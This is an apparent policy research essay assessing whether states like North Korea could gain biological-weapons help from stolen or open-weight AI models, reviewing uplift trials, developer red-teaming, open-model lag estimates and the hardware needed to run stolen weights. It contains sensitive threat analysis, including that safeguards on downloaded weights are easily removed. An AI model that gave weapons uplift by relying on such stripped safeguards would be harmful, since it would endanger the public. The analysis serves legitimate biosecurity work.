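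The nuclear record is weaker evidence about biology than it first appears. North Korea's first nuclear test came in 2006, about fifty years after its scientists began training in the Soviet Union, so it absorbed that knowledge slowly. Much of the help also came from people, who could show North Koreans what to do and watch them do it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* says that most of the explicit knowledge for nuclear weapons is available and that tacit knowledge distinguishes the programs that succeed. But a state with time and spare equipment can sometimes do without a teacher. The same article describes a team that worked out some missing know-how by trial and error, losing several centrifuges and probably weeks of work.

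Apart from foreign help, nuclear and missile programs also have the advantage that their leaders can see whether the weapons work. Scientists cannot report a failed launch as a success to a leader who watched it fail. In April 2012 North Korea publicly admitted that a satellite launch had failed, and it put a satellite in orbit that December. A secret biological program has no comparably visible test. Its scientists could report false progress for years, as Soviet scientists did, and the leadership might learn the truth only when it tried to use the weapon.

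North Korea could therefore probably use a model's advice to make real progress if its leaders gave biology the priority they gave nuclear weapons. It has trained biologists who could understand the advice, but it appears to lack the kind of experienced teachers who helped Vector. A model might replace some of that teaching, and the history supports the argument about stolen weights most strongly on this point. Without that priority, the advice would go to a program short of equipment and practised staff, whose scientists would have strong reasons to hide their failures.

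## Experiments and evaluations on who gains most from AI help

A model can give advice but can't do laboratory work, so its value depends on the skill of the people it advises. The argument about North Korea and Iran assumes that moderately skilled teams gain the most, because novices can't carry out the advice and top experts don't need it. Experiments so far support the claim about novices better than the claim about experts.

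### Why the middle might gain most

Suppose that a model multiplies any team's odds of completing a difficult project by four. The table shows the effect on three invented teams.

| Team | Chance without the model | Chance with it | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 4% | 3 | About 4 |
| Trained biologists with no top specialist | 50% | 80% | 30 | 1.6 |
| Top specialists | 95% | 99% | 4 | 1.04 |

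The trained biologists gain far more percentage points than the other two teams, but the novices have the highest ratio. A study that reports only ratios can therefore make novices look like the main beneficiaries even if they still nearly always fail.

Who gains most depends on how hard the project is. If the goal is a weapon that nobody has made before, the top specialists might start with a 50% chance of success and the trained biologists with 1%, and then the specialists gain the 30 points. A model may also help skilled people more, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. This would put the specialists further ahead with a new weapon, but it hardly matters with a known one, since a team that starts at 95% can gain at most five points. The middle-skill hypothesis is therefore more plausible for known weapons than for new ones.

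### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published randomised trial of whether AI models help people do laboratory biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests.

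The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, chose their own materials from a list, and got no technical instruction. The assessors did not know which participants had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is one person, so it is not evidence that the models made things worse. But the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because hardly anyone in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

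The group with models did slightly better than the internet group on smaller pieces of work. It did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The difference was clearest in the cell culture task, which 68.8% of the model group completed, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The model group also finished it about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a moderate hindrance and a substantial benefit. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they chose it in response to how few people had finished. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, concludes with some confidence that there was no large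 effect.

The novices lacked manual skill, but the models' mistakes also held them back. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so novices with no more manual skill could do better in a repeat of the trial. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some of what they needed was easier to learn by watching.

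The trial provides little evidence about how much trained state scientists would gain. The researchers checked whether people with more biology experience gained more from the models in the cell culture task and found no clear sign of it, but everyone in the trial was close to being a beginner, so the differences in experience were small. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts would benefit more because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. The participants also had only eight weeks, in a laboratory that someone else had equipped, while a state program has years but may struggle to get equipment.

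A smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared novices with and without a model, in this case OpenAI's older o1. It was too small to give statistically significant results.

### Novices on paper

Models help novices much more when the work is answering questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people on eight sets of biology tasks and found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four sets that also had results from experts with only the internet, the novices with models beat the experts.

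The models often did better without a human. On a test of 322 virology troubleshooting questions, experts scored an average of 22% on the portions they took, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. The novices may have scored lower than the models alone partly because they used older models. Zhang and colleagues think users also failed to get the best answers out of the models they had. This supports the first half of the middle-skill hypothesis, that novices waste much of the help. But a state could train its staff to use a model better, or have them accept its answers.

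A model's test score is weak evidence of what its user will achieve, and it can't show which users gain most. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the 2025 trial, had scored 43.8% on the virology test, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. Yet the novices who could consult it for eight weeks were no more likely than the others to complete the core laboratory tasks.

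### Anthropic's two thresholds

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that, of seven leading developers, only Anthropic had reported a trial measuring how much its model helped human participants. Most of the public evidence about trained people using recent models also comes from Anthropic, which judges its models against two thresholds.

A model meets the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, is the threshold in Anthropic's 2026 policy. A model meets it if it can replace a world-leading specialist for a well-resourced team developing a new weapon. An earlier version of CB-2 gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of who a model might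 help, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on an Anthropic report from April 2026.

A weak state program that wants a known weapon falls between these thresholds. Its biologists know more than the people in CB-1, and its goal is less ambitious than the one in CB-2. Finding that a model falls short of CB-2 therefore offers little reassurance about such a program. A model that meets CB-1 probably helps the program somewhat, since trained biologists can use most of the advice that undergraduates can, although they need less of it.

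Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, treats the model as meeting CB-1, though the company could not be fully confident that it does. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can do so without meeting CB-2, which concerns whether it can replace a top specialist. Anthropic expected Mythos 5 to speed up expert teams working on new weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

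Anthropic also wrote that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the model's unprotected biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think that such states were making this a priority, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reached the same two judgments, again with some uncertainty about CB-2, and reported only modest gains over Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic had also treated the less capable Claude Opus 5 as meeting only CB-1.

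Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That concern is close to CB-1.

### How experts reach a rating

For these judgments, Anthropic relies heavily on red teaming, in which specialists try to use the model as an attacker would. They mostly use a version trained without the usual refusals. They develop a catastrophic scenario with the model and then score its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means its help is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it provides insights that few experts in the world could offer.

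The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2. Two of the three chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but the third gave it 0. With disagreement that wide among three people, the chemistry result depends heavily on whom the company asked. None of the experts had given any model a 4.

The scores are also based on written plans. In the September exercise, the same experts produced the scenarios and rated how feasible they were. Anthropic said in June that it could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

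Some of its other trials count mistakes, which is more concrete than a general impression. *Section 2*, from the same outside notes, reports a trial in which people wrote laboratory plans with different models. The plans contained an average of 4.3 critical failures with Claude Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete plan. The averages are probably noisy, because Opus 4.6 did worse than the model it replaced.

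Anthropic also runs automated tests without a human user. In one, Mythos 5 matched some of the best performers among 57 people from the American job market for machine learning in biology. This result makes it more plausible that a model could replace a specialist on a narrow task. But Anthropic gave less weight to such results because models usually do worse in real work than on well-defined tests.

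### Generalists against specialists

The best evidence for the middle-skill hypothesis comes from two exercises with PhD biologists. In the first, Anthropic gave six of them access to Mythos 5 and paired each with an expert in using AI models. The pairs had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists.

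Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. Anthropic concluded that the model seemed to have cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge.

Six teams are too few to show that the generalists were really better. If all the teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five. But this result would have been surprising if specialists had kept a large advantage.

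Anthropic repeated the exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist teams, all using Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists did slightly better, partly because they noticed technical details the model had missed. The graders still could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

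These exercises resemble the test that Karnofsky proposed for second-tier state programs. Of the participants in published studies, general microbiologists with PhDs are probably the most similar to the staff of a weak state program.

The main weakness is that every team had the model. Without it, specialists would probably have done much better than generalists, which would mean the model helped the generalists more, but nobody measured that gap. The teams also only had to write a plan, and each had an AI expert to help.

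Two other trials tested how much Mythos 5 helped trained people with harmful tasks. In one, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Participants generally rated the help as moderate, and Anthropic reported a significant gain over the internet group. The other trial had five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high help with most stages of planning but less with acquisition and production, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Both trials were too small to show whether a moderately skilled team gains more than an expert one.

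### Whether experts get more from a model

Some of Anthropic's findings suggest that AI helps more skilled users more, and that this help does not decline for the most skilled. In its chemistry tests, the model could do more for users who had more expertise and were better at working with it. In the June system card, Anthropic expected Mythos 5 to provide significant help "even (or perhaps especially) to experts in biology". The graders' estimate of 40 to 95 days covered the specialists' plans too, so specialists may also have saved weeks of work.

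The most likely reason is that Mythos 5.1 made mistakes. It sometimes presented guesses as facts and made scaling errors by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge it usually caught these errors, while others left them in their work. Anthropic also asked its own scientifically trained fellows to attempt a weapon design. The model contributed a lot, but the fellows still needed their own subject knowledge to get useful answers, and the resulting plans were only marginally feasible.

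RAND researchers found a less consistent pattern when the model did more of the work itself. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents instructions with increasing biological detail to imitate users with increasing knowledge. The extra detail helped on some tasks, but many models did worse with it on one task. The agents could handle many first steps with specialised biology software that normally requires an expert. If agents become reliable, a user's knowledge may matter less. But the experiment imitated knowledge only through the instructions, and a real expert could also have noticed an agent going wrong and stopped it.

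Experts can get better answers from a model than generalists do and still gain less from it, because they might have known most of the answers already. To find out which group gains more, researchers would have to test both on the same task, with and without the model, and no published study has done this for weapons-related biology. The claim that top experts gain little is therefore mostly an inference from how little room they have to improve. That reasoning works for known weapons but not for new ones, where even the best teams might fail.

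When Anthropic explained why it restricted biology questions in Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programs, and said that frontier models could accelerate them. This concern does not single out weak states, and an advanced program is at least as able to benefit from acceleration as a weak one.

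### Inferring the effect on a weak state program

No published study has tested the kind of team a weak state would have, with trained biologists but no top specialist, working for months in a real laboratory, in secret and with unreliable supplies. The case that such a team would gain most combines evidence that novices with models mostly fail in the laboratory, that generalists with a model can plan almost as well as specialists, and that experienced teachers seem to have saved the Soviet institute Vector years of work.

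The weakest step in this inference is from planning to laboratory work. With AI help, novices became about four times as accurate on written tasks but only about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task. These figures come from different studies with different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the drop. Trained biologists would probably lose less of the benefit, because they already have basic laboratory skills and can recognise some bad advice. But a weapons program needs many skills that ordinary biologists have never practised, and they could be much like novices at those.

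A larger trial could test this with harmless laboratory work. If a model raised trained biologists' success rate from 50% to 80%, researchers would probably detect the effect with only about 50 people in each group. They would need considerably more people to show that generalists gained more than specialists.

For known weapons, the middle-skill hypothesis is more likely true than not, because strong teams have little to gain and beginners struggle to use the advice. For new weapons, the evidence suggests that the most skilled teams would gain most, which would make Russia and China the greater concern. Whether the hypothesis applies to North Korea depends on whether its biologists are more like the generalists with PhDs or the undergraduates. If they are closer to the undergraduates, a stolen model would help them much less than the planning exercises suggest.

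No trial with a comparison group let that group use the best free model, so these trials cannot show how much more a stolen model would help than a free one.

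## Open-weight models as a substitute for stolen ones

North Korean hackers appear to have run open-weight AI models on their own servers, and a university in Pyongyang has built a chatbot that probably relies on one. If open-weight models help a weapons team nearly as much as the best closed models, guarding the closed ones against state hackers does little to prevent biological weapons. The benefit of guarding them depends on how far the open-weight models lag behind and for how long.

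### How much time a theft can save

If North Korea steals a frontier model in January and a company publishes an equally capable open-weight model in May, the theft brings the weapon forward by four months at most, even if the whole project takes ten years. Without the theft, a weapons team could have waited until May and then done the same work.

Even a state that stole every new model on the day it appeared would stay only four months ahead of open-weight models, so its project would finish at most four months sooner. That is short compared with the five years that virologists at the Soviet institute Vector needed to learn weapons work, even with experienced teachers.

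The calculation assumes that an equally capable open-weight model is released in May, and that models with equal scores on general tests are equally helpful with a weapon. If either assumption is wrong, a theft could save years.

### What North Korea and Iran do with AI

The best evidence that North Korean hackers run models themselves comes from Genians, a South Korean security company. In August 2026 it described servers that it attributes to Kimsuky, a group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau that often targets diplomats, academics and security researchers. The group used the servers to control infected computers, test malware and try out AI. Genians found traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running language models on one's own computer.

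The hackers had begun using Ollama and GPT4All after installing them. Ollama creates a pair of key files when someone first starts it, and both files were there. GPT4All had a database that the program creates when a user connects a folder of documents for the model to search before it answers. Genians thinks the group could use this feature to pick out the valuable parts of stolen files. It found no training data or modified models, and concluded that the hackers were still learning how to build existing models into their own tools. They had saved Korean-language tutorials on the subject.

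In *THE OFFLINE TURN*, the newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 considers this evidence credible but notes that it comes from a single company and has not been corroborated. Programs like these can run a small model on an ordinary PC, so finding them is also little evidence of how capable a model the group could run.

The same hackers kept using ChatGPT. Genians recovered questions that the hackers had typed in Korean, with North Korean spellings, then put through Google Translate and pasted into ChatGPT in English. Since they could also run a model privately, they presumably got better answers from ChatGPT. But the developer could see any questions about a biological weapon, and its filters would probably block them, so a private copy would be worth having for that work even if it was less capable.

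North Korea showed its first official chatbot, "Fountain of Wisdom", at an exhibition in Pyongyang between 19 and 30 October 2026. The AI institute at Kim Il Sung University built it with a company that sells smartphones. It answers questions in Korean and English, but only about science and technology. Analysts at 38 North studied a state television report on the chatbot and thought it unlikely that the developers had started from scratch. They suspected it was built on a foreign open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, according to New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*.

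That is an informed guess. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* lists other possibilities, including a model that North Korea trained itself. If 38 North is right, a state institute that wanted a scientific adviser adapted a free foreign model, as the objection predicts. But the chatbot may not need to be very good. The conversations on screen included a question about which medicine to take for a headache, according to Clubic's *La Corée du Nord dévoile son premier chatbot IA*.

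Most other reports describe deception and programming. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) found that malicious users mainly want text, code, images and audio from AI. Lee's *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID* (2025) described a fake military ID that suspected North Korean hackers used against a target in South Korea. According to Clubic, Anthropic in 2025 accused North Koreans of using Claude to invent professional identities, pass coding tests and get remote jobs at large American technology companies, and blocked the accounts. Two North Korean groups also use ARTEX, an open-source program that applies AI to security testing, according to Infobae.

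Park Min-ju, an expert at a conference in Seoul, said North Korean universities use ChatGPT and thought it highly likely that the state also trains hackers with it under surveillance, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* (2025). Scientists at those universities therefore probably already know how to work with an AI model.

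38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) reports that some North Korean workers have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property, and that some look for AI jobs partly to get at proprietary technology. If that is right, at least part of the North Korean state doesn't regard free models as a full substitute. The paper also describes a worker who, during an interview with an AI company, copied the live subtitles into a language model and read out its answers. About 20 other companies showed interest in hiring him for AI work the same day. The interview story comes from one investigator's unpublished notes.

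Iranian hackers use AI for similar purposes. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed hackers it tracked. A few months earlier, OpenAI had reported that members of CyberAv3ngers, which attacks industrial controllers, had asked ChatGPT about such equipment. Microsoft expects Iran, like China, Russia and North Korea, to use AI at more stages of its intrusions, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). Iran has a practical reason to prefer models it can run itself, because its government cut most of the country off from the internet during the 2026 war.

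None of these reports describes a North Korean or Iranian user asking for help with biological weapons, but that is weak evidence that nobody has. Most of the reports come from companies that follow hackers, who are unlikely to be working on pathogens. A developer can see only what happens on its own service, and a biologist who asked a downloaded model such questions on an isolated computer would leave nothing for an outsider to find.

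### How far behind the free models are

Several estimates measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by the age of the closed models that the best open-weight models now match. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares performance on hacking tasks, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reviews outside data on general ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), uses a different general index. Microsoft's estimate concerns multi-step hacking operations, such as a 32-step test in which closed models took over a simulated company network.

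| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, for the model GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, outside data | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Microsoft, in Help Net Security | Complex attacks with many steps | 7 months |

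The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months in a test of whether models could follow furniture assembly from photographs.

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI estimated the gap in hacking at six to ten months for most of 2025 and later at four to seven, but Epoch's estimate for general ability rose from three months to four. AISI and its American counterpart then tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found it the best open-weight model they had seen at offensive hacking but still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

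Open-weight models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still score well below the best closed model. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used. The first closed model to do as well, GPT-5.4, was 3.4 months older. But the best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. A state deciding whether to steal it would want to know how long an open-weight model will take to reach 60, and the 3.4-month lag only measures how much earlier a closed model reached 51.

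There are other reasons to think the published lags are too short. Developers of open-weight models can tune them to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by nearly half. If so, Epoch's four months should be closer to eight. The published lags are also measured between public releases, but a thief inside a developer's network could take a finished model before its release.

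A small difference in reliability can also have a large effect on a long project. In a hypothetical task with 20 steps, all of which the team must get right, a model that is right 95% of the time would get the team through with a probability of 36%. At 90%, the probability falls to 12%. The two models would look similar on a test of single questions, but the better one would be about three times as likely to get the team to the end.

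Comparisons can also overstate a stolen model's advantage over an open-weight one. According to the LessWrong analysis, researchers often test open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly, so the models may be better than they appear. Researchers usually test closed models with the developer's search tools and other supporting software, which a thief who took only the weights would not have. A team also gains nothing from a better model once the free one can answer all its questions.

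### The gap in biology

AISI and Epoch have published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models in hacking and general ability, but there appears to be no comparable estimate for biology. AISI found that frontier models do better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols, and troubleshooting. If open-weight models lag as far in biology as they do in general ability, they have probably reached that level since, but nobody seems to have shown it.

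The most useful direct test is more than a year old. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, to see what a hostile user might achieve. That version did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, and only slightly better than the open-weight models already available.

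The general lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough estimate of when open-weight models reach the capabilities that worried developers. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because the model might help novices. With a lag of four to eight months, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between September 2025 and January 2026. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, the same lag gives October 2026 to February 2027. If biology follows the general trend, stealing Mythos 5 now would therefore gain a state very little.

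Open-weight models' skill at dangerous biology may not follow the trend in their general ability. Some developers make these models partly by distilling closed ones, which The Decoder suggests as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. A distilled model could do well on general tests and still be weak at the dangerous biology that the original refuses to discuss. A developer can also leave sensitive biology out of the training data. This protects better than training the model to refuse, because a user would have to find the missing knowledge and add it back.

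Anyone who holds a model's weights can get around its safeguards. AISI found this easy to do with open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Kimi K3 helped the testers with offensive hacking without any bypass. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) raises the same concern about biology.

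A thief therefore gains no extra freedom by stealing a closed model, only a more capable one.

### The hardware a small team needs

A model can answer questions at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of specialised chips called accelerators. Developers seldom publish the size of their frontier models, so this example again assumes one trillion parameters. Nvidia's H200, a common accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of memory.

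| Storage per parameter | Memory for the weights | H200 accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half a byte | 500 GB | 4 |
| One byte | 1,000 GB | 8 |
| Two bytes | 2,000 GB | 15 |

Manufacturers sell servers with eight accelerators, so at one byte per parameter the model fits in one server, with about 128 gigabytes left for the conversations it is processing. Using half a byte per parameter halves the hardware needed but makes the answers slightly worse. A model five times as large would need five such servers.

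One server is enough to run a model for a laboratory. If 20 scientists each asked 100 questions a day and got 2,000-token answers, the model would generate four million tokens a day, or about 46 a second on average. A server generating a modest 1,000 tokens a second could handle more than 20 times that load. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars on the open market and draws about ten kilowatts. North Korea's hackers probably still held more than $3 billion after the Binance theft.

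38 North's analysts noted that North Korea's lack of large data centres could hamper its use of the most advanced models. They were writing about a public chatbot, for which this is an obstacle. If a million people each asked ten questions a day and got 1,000-token answers, the service would have to generate about 116,000 tokens a second, which would take more than 900 accelerators. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators for months. A secret weapons team needs only eight to run a model, so the lack of large data centres hardly affects it.

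North Korea may struggle to get even eight chips. HRF, an American human rights organisation, noted that the country appears unable to acquire advanced AI chips. The director of Kim Il Sung University's AI institute complained in 2025 that sanctions were hindering its international cooperation. RTVI's *КНДР работает над аналогом ChatGPT и отправляет ИИ-экспертов в Россию* reports that a former South Korean diplomat doubted Russia could supply powerful chips, because it has to import its own. The article also mentions a South Korean politician's claim that North Korea has three semiconductor plants, but they make parts for mobile phones.

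Export controls are better at stopping a country from equipping a data centre than from getting a single server. A buyer of thousands of accelerators needs a large supplier and attracts attention, while a smuggler can buy eight from a reseller. North Korea already has front companies that buy restricted goods, so it could plausibly get one machine. Iran is also under American export controls, but it trades with many more countries, so it has more places to look for one.

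Renting computing power is another way around the controls. Hyuk Kim's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (38 North, 2024) warned that North Korean researchers could use foreign cloud services. According to TechSpot's *Think tank warns that North Korea could use Western cloud services*, Kim named Google Colab and Microsoft Azure as examples and urged providers to screen their customers more carefully. North Koreans who can get hired under an American's name can probably open a cloud account the same way.

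Rented cloud computers suit an open-weight model much better than a stolen one. Thousands of customers already run open-weight models on them, so one more would hardly stand out. A thief running a stolen model there would have to store it on a foreign company's computers while the model's owner and the police were looking for it. In either case, the weapons questions would pass through someone else's computers, which a secret program would want to avoid.

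A stolen model therefore has no hardware advantage over an open-weight model of the same size. Some open-weight models are as large as the one in this example. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about one trillion parameters. If North Korea has the hardware to run a stolen model of that size, it can already run Kimi K2, a capable model that is free to download.

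### When a theft would still pay

The best reply to the objection is that the average lag doesn't show when theft would help most, which is just after a closed model gains an important ability that no open-weight model has. As of September 2026, Anthropic judged that none of its models could replace a world-leading specialist on a team designing a new biological weapon. Whoever stole the first model that could do so would have expert help that no open-weight model provided.

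The head start from stealing a closed model is the time until an open-weight model gains the same ability, minus the time it takes to steal the closed model and set it up. If open-weight models lag by eight months, a state that needs three months to steal the weights and one more to get them running has a head start of four months. If it must also spend six months smuggling in a server, it has no head start. A state that seriously planned such a theft would buy the hardware before stealing the weights.

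Keeping a dangerous model closed gives governments and vaccine makers some time, perhaps a few months, to prepare for what it can do before open-weight models catch up. An attacker who steals the model early in that period can use it while they are still preparing. AISI made a related point about hacking, that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time. The months matter less to a state that is years from a working weapon, as the public evidence suggests North Korea and Iran are with contagious pathogens.

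A theft would save years only if open-weight models stopped catching up with the frontier. That could happen if the companies that publish the best ones decided to keep them closed, or if their governments forced them to. It could also happen if those companies removed dangerous biology from the training data and nobody added it back, or if they could no longer afford the computing power to keep up. Cheap distillation and competition between open developers would help open models keep catching up. If the stolen model leaked onto the internet, the thief would have no advantage over anyone else.

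A government that wanted to deny North Korea AI help with biological and chemical weapons for years would need both to protect closed weights from theft and to keep equally dangerous models off the internet. If such models are soon free to download, protecting the closed weights delays a state by only a few months. Keeping them off the internet does little to hold back a capable state if its hackers can steal the closed ones.

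Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, including GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. How long a stolen American model would stay ahead of open-weight ones depends largely on what those companies publish next and whether Beijing lets them keep publishing.

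## Doctrine and conduct as evidence of motive

A stolen model would help North Korea make biological weapons only if its leaders wanted better ones, and it isn't obvious why they would. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) reports that some nongovernmental experts think the country may have assembled about 50 nuclear warheads. The leadership doesn't admit to having biological weapons, so it has never explained what they would be for. Outsiders must infer the motive from what North Korea says about its nuclear weapons and from how it has behaved.

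### Uses that analysts propose

North Korea first turned to chemical and possibly biological weapons to counter stronger American and South Korean forces, and built its extensive nuclear and missile programs later, according to 38 North. In 2024 the State Department still described the biological program as a way to offset those forces' superiority, NK News reported. That aim may explain why North Korea started a program, but nuclear weapons now provide much of the offset. North Korea would have a reason to improve the program now only if it served a purpose that nuclear weapons serve badly.

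Secret attack is the most obvious purpose that biological or chemical weapons could serve and nuclear weapons could not, because nobody can pass off a nuclear explosion as a natural event. Bennett, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Risks of North Korean Chemical and Biological Weapons, Electromagnetic Pulse*, suggest that Kim Jong Un might be tempted to try small, deniable attacks if his rule became unstable. One aim could be to turn South Koreans against the American troops in their country. But an outbreak is easiest to deny when it resembles an ordinary one, so a state that wanted only deniability would have little use for a model that could help design something new.

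Other analysts think biological weapons give North Korea an option short of nuclear war. Andrew Weber, the former Pentagon official who considers the program advanced, has said North Korea is "far more likely to use biological weapons than nuclear ones". The Week's *How significant is the North Korea germ warfare threat?* adds that North Korea's leaders may expect the United States to treat a biological attack as less severe than a nuclear one.

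North Korea might also want to disrupt ports and air bases at the start of a war, before American reinforcements arrived. The specialists at the Sandia National Laboratories roundtable thought it might attack the chokepoints that supply South Korea and Japan. Bennett and colleagues expect panic to do at least as much damage as illness, since other countries might close their borders and the United States might pause its reinforcements. But people take days or longer to fall ill, so North Korea would have to attack before the war began, which could warn its enemies.

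Chemical weapons act immediately and would suit many of the same purposes as biological weapons. Dan Pinkston, a professor in Seoul, expects that North Korea would use them before nuclear weapons if enemy troops were advancing on Pyongyang, according to DW's *North Korea* (2026). If he is right, North Korea already has an option short of nuclear war, and better biological weapons would add little to it.

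Coercion is a weaker explanation. Sandia's specialists thought North Korea probably uses its weapons programs, including chemical and biological ones, as leverage to keep the regime in power and gain influence abroad. But Bennett and colleagues found that the country relies on nuclear weapons for threats in peacetime. A government can't easily threaten others with a weapon it denies having, although hints may be enough. Kim's televised visit to a biopesticide plant in June 2015 came ten days after news that the United States had accidentally sent live anthrax to South Korea. Bennett and colleagues read the timing as a message about North Korea's own abilities, though it could be a coincidence.

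The last proposed use is as insurance. If the United States destroyed North Korea's nuclear forces, a small hidden biological stock might survive, and a collapsing regime could use it for revenge. This motive is strongest while the nuclear arsenal is small. US defence intelligence estimated in 2025 that North Korea had ten or fewer intercontinental missiles and could have 50 by 2035, so the motive should weaken over time. A hidden stock also can't deter an attack unless the attacker knows about it.

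### Reasons to hold back

According to Davenport, Kim calls nuclear weapons the "backbone" of North Korea's deterrence and war strategies. Bennett and colleagues think a biological attack on a city has become less likely since the country acquired nuclear weapons, but only because a nuclear attack could kill more people.

The strongest reason for restraint is the threat of retaliation. Press (2022), an American political scientist, argues that North Korea's own use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons is the most likely route to American nuclear use on the peninsula. This contradicts the idea that Washington would treat a biological attack as less severe. Kim's motive depends on which of these views he believes, and nobody outside his circle knows. In 2026, US intelligence agencies expected that American and allied forces would probably continue to deter North Korea.

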